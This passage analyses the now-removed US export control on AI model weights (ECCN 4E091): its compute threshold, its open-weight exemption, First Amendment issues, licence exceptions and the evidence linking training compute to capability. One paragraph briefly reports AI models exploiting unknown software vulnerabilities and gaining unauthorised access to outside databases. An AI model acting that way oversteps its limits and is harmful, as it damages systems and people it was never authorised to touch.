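These amounts are far larger than those developers have reported for related models. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens for an earlier model in the Kimi series, or about 3 × 10^24 operations. Trilogy AI's *The Gap Closes Again*, a newsletter article, gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens for DeepSeek V4-Pro, or 9.7 × 10^24 operations. The leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has no public token count. If its developer used 33 trillion tokens, the total would be 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and at 100 trillion it would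 be 6.2 × 10^25.

The formula leaves out some computation, including attention and generating answers during reinforcement learning. Attention probably does not close the gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters as *Kimi K3*, whose model card shows that 69 of its 93 layers use a form of attention designed to limit computation on long passages. Reinforcement learning is harder to rule out, because a developer can use a lot of computation for it without reporting the amount.

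On these estimates, the Note 2 figure was still below 10^26 operations in November 2026, so the threshold would not have moved. Note 2 would therefore have excluded no models, because any closed model trained with fewer operations than the figure was already below the threshold.

That result is odd because open models had meanwhile come close to the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts them an average of four months behind since January 2026. They were also trained with much less compute. Epoch's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Suppose an American company trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro now outperforms it. The company's weights would have stayed controlled until BIS removed the entry, although anyone could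 download a better model. BIS had wanted to exempt such models, but it measured the best published model by the compute needed to reproduce it, and efficient developers kept that amount low.

Distillation could have raised the Note 2 figure. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* mentions allegations that Chinese developers trained open models on the outputs of proprietary American ones. Under the third technical note, a developer who did this on a large enough scale had to count the training of the American model too. If that model took 3 × 10^26 operations and the open model took 2 × 10^25, the open model's total would be at least 3.2 × 10^26. If no other published method could produce an equally capable model with less compute, the Note 2 figure might then have risen to that level, which would have released other American models from control.

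The choice of benchmarks also affects which published model counts as the most advanced. GLM-5.3 is fourth in the Artificial Analysis ranking but leads the open models on Epoch's index of cyber capabilities, where it scores about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. A general aggregate might therefore put a different model first than a test of the abilities that worried BIS would.

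### The case for leaving open weights alone

When BIS wrote the rule, it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models to be less capable than the best closed ones. It decided that "for now" the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. In its view, publication allowed small research groups to study the safety of open models and develop defences against cyberattacks. It also allowed small companies to build products that the large developers lacked the expertise to make, as they had done with foreign-language translation, and let governments and independent researchers examine the models. BIS said it would keep monitoring the risks.

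*The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the exemption left most open-source development outside the controls. A developer needed a licence to send closed weights above the threshold to a university in Brazil, and BIS would refuse it by default. If the developer put the same file on a public website, both the university and a foreign army could download it without a licence.

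BIS's reasons for strict licensing strengthen the objection. The agency argued that a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent access to a model, and that stopping further copies would be difficult. Publication is certain to have the same effect. Khawam writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish. The cyber risk is also more concrete than it was in January 2025. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

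BIS could answer that developers had a commercial reason not to use the exemption for published weights. It noted that they closely guarded their most advanced closed weights, and publishing a valuable model to avoid a licence would give it away to competitors. This reasoning applies to a company that sells access to its model, but not to one that wants to win users by giving its model away, or to a government that wants its country's technology to spread.

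Controlling the publication of American models would also have done little about foreign ones. One essay in Just Security, a journal on law and security policy, argues that export controls on open models would require developers to check their users' identities, which would destroy open access without reducing foreign risks much. Another essay in the journal argues that shutting down American open-weight development would move the rest of the world to Chinese models. Chinese companies held the top places in the late 2026 ranking, which supports this argument, but publishing a model better than theirs could still be harmful. The case for the exemption was therefore good while open models trailed, but it would weaken if an American developer published a model ahead of them all.

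Officials can regulate open models without banning them. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban a "terrible idea" but argues that developers of open models, like those of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. This duty would apply before release, when the developer can still change the model.

### Whether weights are speech

A licence requirement for publishing weights would also have raised a problem under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require a speaker to get official permission first. The closest precedents concern encryption software, whose export the government controlled in the 1990s.

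Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. Source code is the form of a program that people write and read. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held, by two votes to one, that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas. It found the export licensing scheme an unconstitutional prior restraint because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and courts could not review their decisions. The panel stressed that it was not ruling on all software, and it left open the status of object code, the version that machines run. The opinion is not binding precedent because the full court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government then relaxed the rules.

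Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his computer law course. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. But because code also makes a computer do something, the government could restrict it if it showed that the restriction served a substantial interest, such as national security, and would actually reduce a real harm. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules met that test.

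Several writers argue that weights deserve similar or greater protection. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that language models are "pure speech" because they model expressive activity, so restrictions on them should face the most demanding review. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision about how social media companies select and arrange posts. He argues that an AI company exercises the same kind of editorial control when it chooses training data and sets a model's goals, and that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), written for a government inquiry into open models, argues that the First Amendment limits restrictions on publishing them.

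Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replies that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. A programmer can learn an encryption method by reading Bernstein's code, but nobody learns a developer's ideas by reading a trillion weights. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) makes the same distinction and concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

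A model's output may not be its developer's speech either. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that chatbots produce countless ideas that neither their makers nor their users have had or endorsed, so no protected speaker is communicating. He accepts that the First Amendment still applies, though less strictly, when the government regulates tools that help people speak. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a similar position and leaves open the possibility that weights have some protection.

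Rozenshtein's distinction is persuasive for the weights file itself, and it matches the limit the *Bernstein* panel put on its own ruling. The editorial choices Barthold describes are real, but they affect what a model writes far more than they communicate anything to a person who receives its weights. Under *Junger*, weights may still have some protection, since researchers publish them partly so that others can study them.

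4E091 largely avoided the First Amendment problem. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish, and Note 1 let developers publish weights without a licence. BIS required licences for private transfers, such as a company sending its weights to a foreign data centre, which have a much weaker claim to be speech. BIS explained the exemption in terms of costs and benefits, not the Constitution, but removing it would have given a challenger a far better case. It would also have revived one of the defects that the *Bernstein* panel identified, because ECRA exempts licensing decisions from the usual statutory process for court challenges to agencies. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) regards the status of weights as unsettled but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. Going by *Bernstein*, those would include clear standards,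 firm deadlines and prompt review by a judge.

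## Which transfers of weights needed a licence

Under 4E091, the export, reexport or in-country transfer of controlled weights needed a licence, but training a model did not. The number of training operations determined only whether the weights were controlled. A developer in California could train a model with 10^27 operations and sell access to it without BIS's permission.

Under 4E091, a developer committed no violation until it transferred the weights without authorisation, however large the training run. Under a law against unauthorised training, the developer would commit a violation as soon as the training run passed the compute limit, and the government would not have to show that anything had crossed a border.

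The timing of a transfer could matter because the count of training operations rose as training went on. If a developer split a run between California and Germany, the two sites would have to exchange updated weights throughout training. Every copy sent to Germany after the count reached 10^26 would have been an export of controlled weights.

BIS limited some training through its chip rules. To import advanced chips without a licence, companies in the listed destinations had to promise not to rent them to companies from elsewhere for training 4E091 models. Approved data-centre operators accepted a similar condition, although they could fine-tune an existing 4E091 model using up to 25 percent as many operations as its original training.

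### How BIS would review applications

The licence requirement applied to every destination, including close allies. BIS described its policy for reviewing applications in three ways. In one part of the preamble, it said that every application would face a presumption of denial. In another, it said that there would be a presumption of approval for the listed destinations and of denial for all others. In the regulation itself, the presumption of denial applied to recipients that were headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, outside the listed destinations.

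Legal guides differed on how licence applications would be reviewed. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) told exporters to expect a presumption of denial for every application, while Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gave the headquarters test. Perkins Coie's version is correct because the regulation prevails over the preamble. The choice matters for a company such as the German subsidiary of an Indian firm, which faced a presumption of denial because of its parent, although its location alone would have earned a presumption of approval.

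BIS justified the strict policy by citing the harm a single diversion could do, and said a presumption of denial would ensure consistent scrutiny of each recipient's security. The need for scrutiny does not fully explain the presumption, because BIS could have scrutinised every application case by case without it. The presumption also means that the applicant loses when the evidence is evenly balanced.

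### License Exception AIA

Most transfers within the allied group would not have needed a licence application, because BIS created License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), the only licence exception for weights. It covered recipients headquartered in a listed destination, as long as they stored the weights in a secure facility and were not located in Macau or an arms-embargoed destination. Unlike exporters of chips, exporters of weights did not have to collect a certificate from the recipient.

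| Headquarters of recipient and ultimate parent | Location of recipient | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Listed destination | Listed destination | No application if the facility is secure |
| Listed destination | Other country, not arms-embargoed or Macau | No application if the facility is secure |
| Listed destination | Arms-embargoed destination or Macau | Licence needed, with no presumption in the regulation |
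| Any other country | Anywhere | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |

The licence exception depended more on where a company had its headquarters than on where its data centre was. An American company could receive weights under it at a data centre in Brazil, but a Brazilian company could not do so at one in Germany.

The exception covered entities "headquartered, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered," in a listed destination, so a subsidiary headquartered in Germany with a Chinese parent arguably qualified through its own headquarters. BIS plainly meant to exclude such subsidiaries, because it wrote in the preamble that nobody could use the exception for an entity whose ultimate parent was headquartered outside the listed destinations. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes the exception in the same way.

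The security conditions came from the standards for approved data-centre operators. The facility had to meet requirements consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's security programme for cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Guards had to patrol at all hours, unless the site had an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. The operator had to vet everyone with unescorted access and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of an arms-embargoed destination or Macau.

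Other conditions dealt with theft over a network. The operator had to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave through any interface with access to them. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined program interface, such as one for querying the model. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 4 terabytes, which a thief could copy in six months at about 250 kilobytes a second. Many home internet connections are faster than that, so the stricter condition would have applied to almost any useful connection.

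It is less clear whether these security conditions also applied inside the listed destinations, but the safer reading is that they did. The regulation authorised transfers of weights only in the paragraph that contained the conditions, and BIS also wrote that exporters could not use the exception without meeting them. In one passage of the preamble, however, BIS presented transfers to the listed destinations as the basic case and transfers elsewhere as an addition, which suggests that the conditions applied only to the addition.

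### Foreign employees

Under the EAR, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States normally counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Without an exemption, an AI company in San Francisco would have needed a licence before a Chinese or Indian engineer on its staff could work with controlled weights.

BIS exempted permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the listed destinations, whatever the employee's nationality. The preamble referred more loosely to "persons employed by" such companies, but a short-term contractor could not safely rely on that wording. The exemption covered only access to the weights. If an employee took a copy to Beijing, that was an ordinary export.

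### Use through an interface

BIS put no new restriction on using a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The user receives the model's answers, while the weights stay on the developer's server. This was consistent with the bureau's earlier view that using software on a US server is not an export.

BIS also had a security reason for controlling the location of weights while leaving interfaces open. Developers build in safeguards that stop a model from helping with tasks such as making biological weapons, and someone who holds the weights can remove those safeguards more easily than someone who can only send questions. BIS therefore expected this approach to give the world most of the benefit of advanced models at less risk. It told approved data-centre operators that it would restrict interfaces abroad only if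 it placed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

The argument depends on the safeguards working, because a hostile user with an account can still ask for help with a cyberattack. The government later took a much stricter approach to two models. On 12 June 2026, it directed the American developer Anthropic to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic took both models offline to comply, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions at the end of the month after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5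 export restrictions*). 4E091 was still in the regulations at the time, but it did not restrict either kind of access that the directive stopped.

### Weights trained outside the United States

US export law usually follows American goods and technology, but some foreign-made items also come under it because of how they were made. The provisions that do this are called foreign direct product rules. BIS wrote one for weights, in section 734.9(l) of the EAR. It worked in four steps:

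1. The weights had to meet the description in 4E091, so they were unpublished and their training had reached 10^26 operations.
2. A plant outside the United States, or a "major component" of one, had to have produced them. BIS treated a data centre as the plant, and its chips and servers as major components.
3. The plant or component had to be subject to the EAR itself and fall under one of the entries for advanced chips and computers, such as 3A090.
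4. The weights had to be going somewhere, and any destination in the world was enough.

The third step could hold even if the chips had never been in the United States. Another foreign direct product rule already covered advanced chips made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. For example, if a factory in Taiwan made a chip with American tools and a French company used it to train a model, US law would cover the chip because of the tools and the weights because of the chip.

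Foreign weights that met all four steps were treated like American ones, so License Exception AIA was available on the same terms and not every transfer needed an application. BIS made a drafting error in section 734.9(l), which referred readers to the review policy for chips. According to the preamble, foreign weights were to have the same review policy as other weights under 4E091.

BIS stated that further training on other hardware did not remove a foreign developer's weights from US control. For example, weights trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations on controlled chips would have stayed under control after fine-tuning with another 10^25 operations on chips outside US jurisdiction. Otherwise, developers could have avoided the rule by running a brief final stage of training on uncontrolled hardware.

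Weights trained in the reverse order are harder to classify. If the developer used 9 × 10^25 operations on controlled chips and then 2 × 10^25 on uncontrolled ones, the model crossed the threshold on the uncontrolled chips. BIS's statement concerned weights that already fell under 4E091 before the further training, so it did not cover this case. BIS could have argued that the controlled chips "produced" the weights because they performed most of the operations, but it set no minimum share of operations for this.

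### Cloud providers and red flag 28

A cloud company that rents out chips may train a model for a customer without owning the weights or sending them abroad. BIS dealt with this by adding red flag 28 to its list of warning signs that should make an exporter ask questions before going ahead.

The American subsidiary of an Indian company could lawfully rent a cluster in Virginia and train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Collecting the weights in Virginia would not be an export, but sending them to the parent company in India would need a licence. BIS warned that if the subsidiary sent them without a licence, the cloud provider might have aided and abetted the violation.

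The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one before the export. In the preamble, BIS discussed only cloud providers in the United States and the American subsidiaries of foreign companies. The red flag itself was broader, covering any customer with a headquarters or ultimate parent outside the listed destinations, and any computing service that helped to train a 4E091 model.

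The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also issued warnings that did not depend on the amount of training compute. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* explains that supplying advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider may require a licence if the provider uses them to train models for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The concern is that the models could be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. To answer red flag 28, a provider had to know roughly how large the training run was, but for this warning it had to know who the customer was and what the model might do. In the same guidance, BIS told exporters that they may not "self-blind" to avoid a licence requirement.

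### Four transfers

In the following cases, the weights are unpublished, their training took 2 × 10^26 operations, and neither note to 4E091 excludes them.

An American lab that copies its weights to its own servers in Germany is exporting them. It does not need to apply for a licence if the German facility meets the security conditions, because the lab is headquartered in the United States. If the facility fails them, the lab must apply. A presumption of approval for Germany appears in the preamble but not in the regulation.

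**The same lab sends the weights to a data centre in Malaysia.** Malaysia is not a listed destination, so whether the lab needs a licence depends on who receives the weights. If the lab owns and runs the data centre, License Exception AIA applies on the same terms as in Germany. If a Malaysian company receives the weights, the lab needs a licence and faces a presumption of denial. Becoming an approved data-centre operator would not help the Malaysian company, because such operators could store 4E091 weights outside the listed destinations only at facilities that companies from those destinations owned or operated.

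If a French lab trains a model in France on American-designed chips, the weights are subject to the EAR because the chips are. The lab can send the weights to its own secure site in Brazil under the exception, because its headquarters is in France. To send them to a Brazilian company, it needs a licence from BIS, even if no American company is involved in the sale, and BIS reviews such applications with a presumption of denial.

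**A customer in India uses the American lab's model through an interface.** The weights do not move, so nobody needs a licence under 4E091. The same is true if the customer pays the lab to fine-tune a private version and the new weights stay on the lab's servers. But if the lab wants to serve its Indian customers faster from a data centre in India, it must send the weights there, and the rules in the Malaysian case apply.

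BIS left the Indian customer free to use the American model's interface, but the customer could still have needed a licence to transfer a model trained on the answers. Suppose it had trained its own model in India on controlled chips, using 5 × 10^24 operations, and had used 20 percent of them to train on unpublished answers from the American model. Under the note on generated data, it would have had to add the 2 × 10^26 operations that trained the American model to its own count. Its small model would then have fallen under 4E091, and the foreign direct product rule would have brought the weights under US law. Selling them to another Indian company would have been an in-country transfer that needed a licence, and the application would have faced a presumption of denial.

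### Objections to the rule's reach

Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry and from American partners and allies over the effects of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS gave its reasons in the preamble but invited comments only after issuing the rule, because ECRA exempts export controls from the usual requirement to seek comments first.

The control on weights raised a question of sovereignty for foreign governments. The French lab's sale to Brazil might be legal in both countries and still need a US licence. BIS reasoned that stolen weights are equally dangerous wherever they were trained, and that no one could train at this scale without advanced chips. It had found that many foreign developers were using chips made with American technology. This explains why BIS wanted jurisdiction and how it could claim it, but does not show that BIS was better placed than the French government to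 judge the sale, especially since BIS had listed France partly because of the French government's measures against diversion.

The choice of listed destinations was also open to challenge. Only 10 of the 27 members of the European Union were on the list. A German lab needed a US licence to send controlled weights to a company in Poland or Portugal, both NATO allies, and BIS reviewed applications under a presumption of denial. BIS said it had chosen destinations where the government worked to prevent diversion and companies were likely to use AI in ways that served the common interests of the United States and its allies. It gave no assessment of individual countries, so a government left off the list could not tell which criterion it had not met.

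Industry had reason to object to the cost of storing models abroad. Developers serve customers from nearby data centres, and the security conditions would have required many of those sites to change their buildings, staffing and networks. BIS replied that the licence exception and the delayed compliance dates reduced the burden, and that the controls did not affect the vast majority of AI technology. It expected the whole rule, including the chip controls, to produce about 800 additional submissions. That figure measures only the paperwork, which would have been a small part of the cost for a developer using License Exception AIA.

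## Whether training compute picks out the weights worth controlling

BIS wanted to control the models that could do the most damage in the wrong hands, but the Commerce Control List classifies items by technical features that an exporter can check. It chose training compute as that feature. In the preamble to the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS argued as follows:

1. For a fixed architecture (the design of a model's operations and how they fit together), more training compute goes with better performance.
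2. Models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations are already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controls on them would not work.
3. The next generation of models, trained with 10^26 operations, will make it significantly easier to threaten national security.
4. Adversaries cannot use a model without its weights, and they cannot train their own without thousands of advanced chips.
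5. Training compute is therefore a "reasonable proxy" for performance, and closed weights above 10^26 operations should need a licence.

BIS accepted that "better measures of model capabilities may become available" and said it would consider them.

### How closely performance follows compute

The evidence for a general link between training compute and benchmark scores is good. Epoch AI often has to estimate a model's training compute because the developer has not disclosed it. It fits a curve to models whose compute and benchmark scores are both known, then reads off the compute that would normally produce the scores of the model in question. To check the method, Epoch hid the true figure for one known model at a time and estimated it from the scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, across models whose actual compute differed by a factor of about 50.

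Though small for research, an error of that size is large for a rule with a sharp threshold. A model trained with anywhere from 4.5 × 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^26 operations could plausibly perform like a typical model trained with 10^26. DeepSeek-V2 was trained with 10^24 operations and scored like a model trained with 4.6 times as many. Meta's largest Llama 3 model was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 and scored like one trained with about two-thirds as many. The true spread is probably wider, because Epoch fitted its curve only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

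BIS had claimed a consensus only that, for a fixed architecture, more training compute should produce a better model. But 4E091 applied one compute threshold to models from different developers and years, with different designs, data and training methods.

Reinforcement learning shows how much the training method affects a model's capability. Researchers measure pre-training by its loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability scale, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

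These scores suggest that an operation can add more capability at one stage of training than at another. They do not refute BIS, because 4E091 counted at least part of the computation in reinforcement learning. A direct test would need the total training compute of each model, which OpenAI has not published. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 cannot replace those figures, because Epoch derived it from benchmark scores.

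Training compute also does not show what a model does. Epoch's list of large models includes the video generators Sora and Veo, which Epoch believes took more than 10^25 operations to train. 4E091 covered any kind of AI model, so it would have applied to a video generator trained with 10^26 operations, even though such a model could not help anyone write malware or grow a pathogen. A specialised biology model trained with 10^24 operations would not have been covered, because BIS had dropped the executive order's lower threshold for such models.

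### How fast the required compute falls

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of roughly 2 to 6. If the factor is 3, a developer needs only 3 × 10^25 operations to match a model that took 9 × 10^25 a year earlier.

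*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly tracks how the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time. It places models on a common capability scale and groups those with similar scores. In each group, it finds the first model with known training compute, then looks for later models that reached the same level with less. The paper also estimates how much capability rises each year at a fixed amount of compute. The estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units per year on its scale, with a median of about 0.4.

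Even the low estimates matter for a fixed threshold. Suppose a model needed exactly 10^26 operations when 4E091 took effect in January 2025. By the time BIS removed the entry 22 months later, an equally capable model would have needed:

| Yearly reduction in compute | Operations needed in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| 2.83 times | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| 60 times | 5 × 10^22 |

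At the slowest of these rates, a developer in November 2026 could have matched any model that needed up to 3.6 × 10^26 training operations in January 2025 without reaching the threshold.

The figure of 2.83 comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) questions what such averages mean. It uses theory and experiments to separate the gains from individual innovations, and finds that some gains grow with the size of the training run. It extrapolates that two innovations whose gains grow this way could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer. The other was a better balance between parameters and data, which produced the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

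If larger training runs gain more from efficiency improvements, part of the apparent progress over time came from developers' growing budgets. A group with a small cluster cannot assume it will get the same savings as a leading laboratory. This weakens the fear that anyone will soon be able to train a dangerous model cheaply, but it gives BIS little help, because runs just below 10^26 operations are very large and should get most of the benefit.

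Progress may also have accelerated. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed set of data from its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the logarithmic measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Larger training runs, better methods or both could produce this pattern, so it does not show how fast required compute is now falling. But if better methods explain much of it, estimates of that rate based on earlier years are too low.

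### Whether the dangerous models were above the line

BIS was right that many strong models were already available abroad, but this does not explain why it set the threshold at 10^26 operations. In Epoch's list from mid-2025, the largest estimate for a foreign model was 3.6 × 10^25 operations, for the Chinese model GLM-4-Plus. Meta had published the weights of its largest Llama 3 model, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25. BIS could therefore have set the threshold at about 4 × 10^25 without controlling anything that foreign suppliers were known to offer. Few models fell between 4 × 10^25 and 10^26 in January 2025, so the choice made little difference at first.

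BIS's prediction about the next generation was partly right. AI models have since found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report first published by the Carnegie Endowment. But BIS was wrong to link such capabilities to 10^26 operations.

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model known to have passed the threshold. Epoch estimates that its training took 4.6 × 10^26 operations, more than four times the threshold. No public evidence shows that it made serious harm easier than rival models trained with far less compute did. One of those rivals, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out the same month, and Epoch estimates that its training took about 3.4 × 10^25 operations. Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and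 had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced.

The clearest evidence against the threshold comes from Anthropic's later models. In December 2026 the company said that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 operations, and that many used "considerably less". The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Many of the strongest models of 2026 would therefore have been outside 4E091 even if BIS had enforced it.

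The open-weight model GLM-5.3 is probably another example. Its developer probably used far fewer than 10^26 operations to train it, yet Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that its attacks worked against six versions of Firefox.

Some evidence favours BIS. A forum user replying to backslashN noted that Anthropic's statement applied to most of its models, not all, and guessed that the Mythos and Fable models had used more than 10^26 operations. The government thought Mythos 5 and Fable 5 dangerous enough to restrict in June 2026. If the guess is correct, the threshold would have covered the two models that worried officials most that year, but not others with serious capabilities.

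As the compute needed to reach a given capability fell, BIS would have had to lower its threshold to keep covering models with that capability. *The Closing Window* makes the same argument about rules on training. But each reduction in the threshold would have covered more models like those already available abroad, which BIS had said it was pointless to control.

### Capability without the weights

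Running a particular closed model requires its weights or access to a computer that holds them, but an adversary may be able to get similar abilities in other ways.

One way is distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's answers. The note on generated data in 4E091 affected only the classification of the new model's weights, so it did not stop a developer in an arms-embargoed destination from collecting answers through an interface and training a model on them for its own use.

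A model can also be made more capable by spending more computation when it is used, for example by having it reason at length or try many answers and keep the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as those above it. The gains have limits, and a GPT-4-level model might not make good use of most of a 100,000-fold increase in computation. Still, some systems have kept improving as their computation grew by a factor of 10,000.

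BIS could not easily have counted computation at the time of use toward the threshold. Export classification applies to the item, and the same file of weights can be run for a second on one question or for a week on another. A threshold that included this computation would have given the same file different classifications for different users.

There is still reason to protect the strongest closed weights despite both objections. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used for pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A thief could therefore adapt a model trained with 10^26 operations using fewer than 10^24. This supports BIS's view that stolen weights are especially dangerous, but the same reasoning applies to a strong model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations.

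### How many models passed 10^26

Two groups of researchers published forecasts in 2025:

| Forecast | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Start of 2027 | About 30 | About 10 to 80 |
| Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of runs. It then assumes that the training compute of other models will be distributed below that maximum as in past years. The low and high ends of its ranges assume that investment stalls or booms, respectively. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start from the total computing power available for AI and divide it among models according to trends from 2017 to 2023. They regard their central estimates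 as closer to a minimum because their database covers only notable models.

No public count exists for late 2026, and the few known figures are hard to compare with the forecasts. Epoch's list from mid-2025 contains two models above 10^26 operations, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. Epoch calls its estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, speculative and gives a likely range starting at 5 × 10^25.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, said on 30 November 2026 that leading models were at roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His figure is compatible with Anthropic's statement if each developer trains a few very large models and many smaller ones. It also suggests slower growth than in the past. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the compute of the largest models had grown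 about fivefold a year. At that rate, a successor to Grok-3 would have reached about 8 × 10^27 operations by the time Sacks spoke.

The number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations is therefore probably higher than the two on Epoch's list, but it could easily be below the 30 that Epoch expected. Most of the 2026 releases from Anthropic, one of the leading developers, added nothing to the total. Kumar and Manning's forecast for 2028 could still be right, because they expect the count to rise faster each year.

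The forecasts also understate how many sets of weights 4E091 could have covered. Epoch counts a model and its later variants as one because they come from the same main training run. Under 4E091, each fine-tuned version was a separate set of controlled parameters. Epoch would count a large model with 20 private versions for different customers as one model, but an exporter would have had to classify 20 sets of weights.

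### Filters and prohibitions

The main defence of compute thresholds and the main criticism of them both date from 2024, before BIS wrote 4E091. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute is the best available measure for deciding which models regulators should examine, because regulators can express it as a number, developers know it early, and outsiders can verify it to some extent. But Heim and Koessler regard compute as an imperfect proxy for risk, so they recommend it only as an initial filter, after which tests of a model's capabilities should help determine what its developer has to do. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also describes thresholds as a way to select models for evaluation, reporting and incident monitoring.

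The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her description of fixed thresholds as "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Later evidence has supported Hooker on how quickly the link between compute and capability changes. Reinforcement learning raised capability without lowering loss, and Anthropic's models advanced the frontier without passing 10^26 operations. Her prediction that thresholds would fail to reduce risk is harder to judge, partly because BIS never enforced 4E091. Heim and Koessler's narrower claim, that compute is useful as an initial filter, has held up better. Large runs still tend to produce strong models, and a filter can tolerate mistakes if closer examination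 follows. But the evidence from 2026 shows that a filter at 10^26 would miss models that deserve examination.

Their defence does not extend to 4E091, where the threshold itself triggered the licence requirement. BIS planned to consider the model's performance, the destination and the recipient's security when reviewing licence applications, and could argue that this review was the closer examination. But for most recipients outside the listed destinations, the review began with a presumption of denial. The entry's only other allowance for capability was the exclusion for models below the best published one, which also relied on a count of operations.

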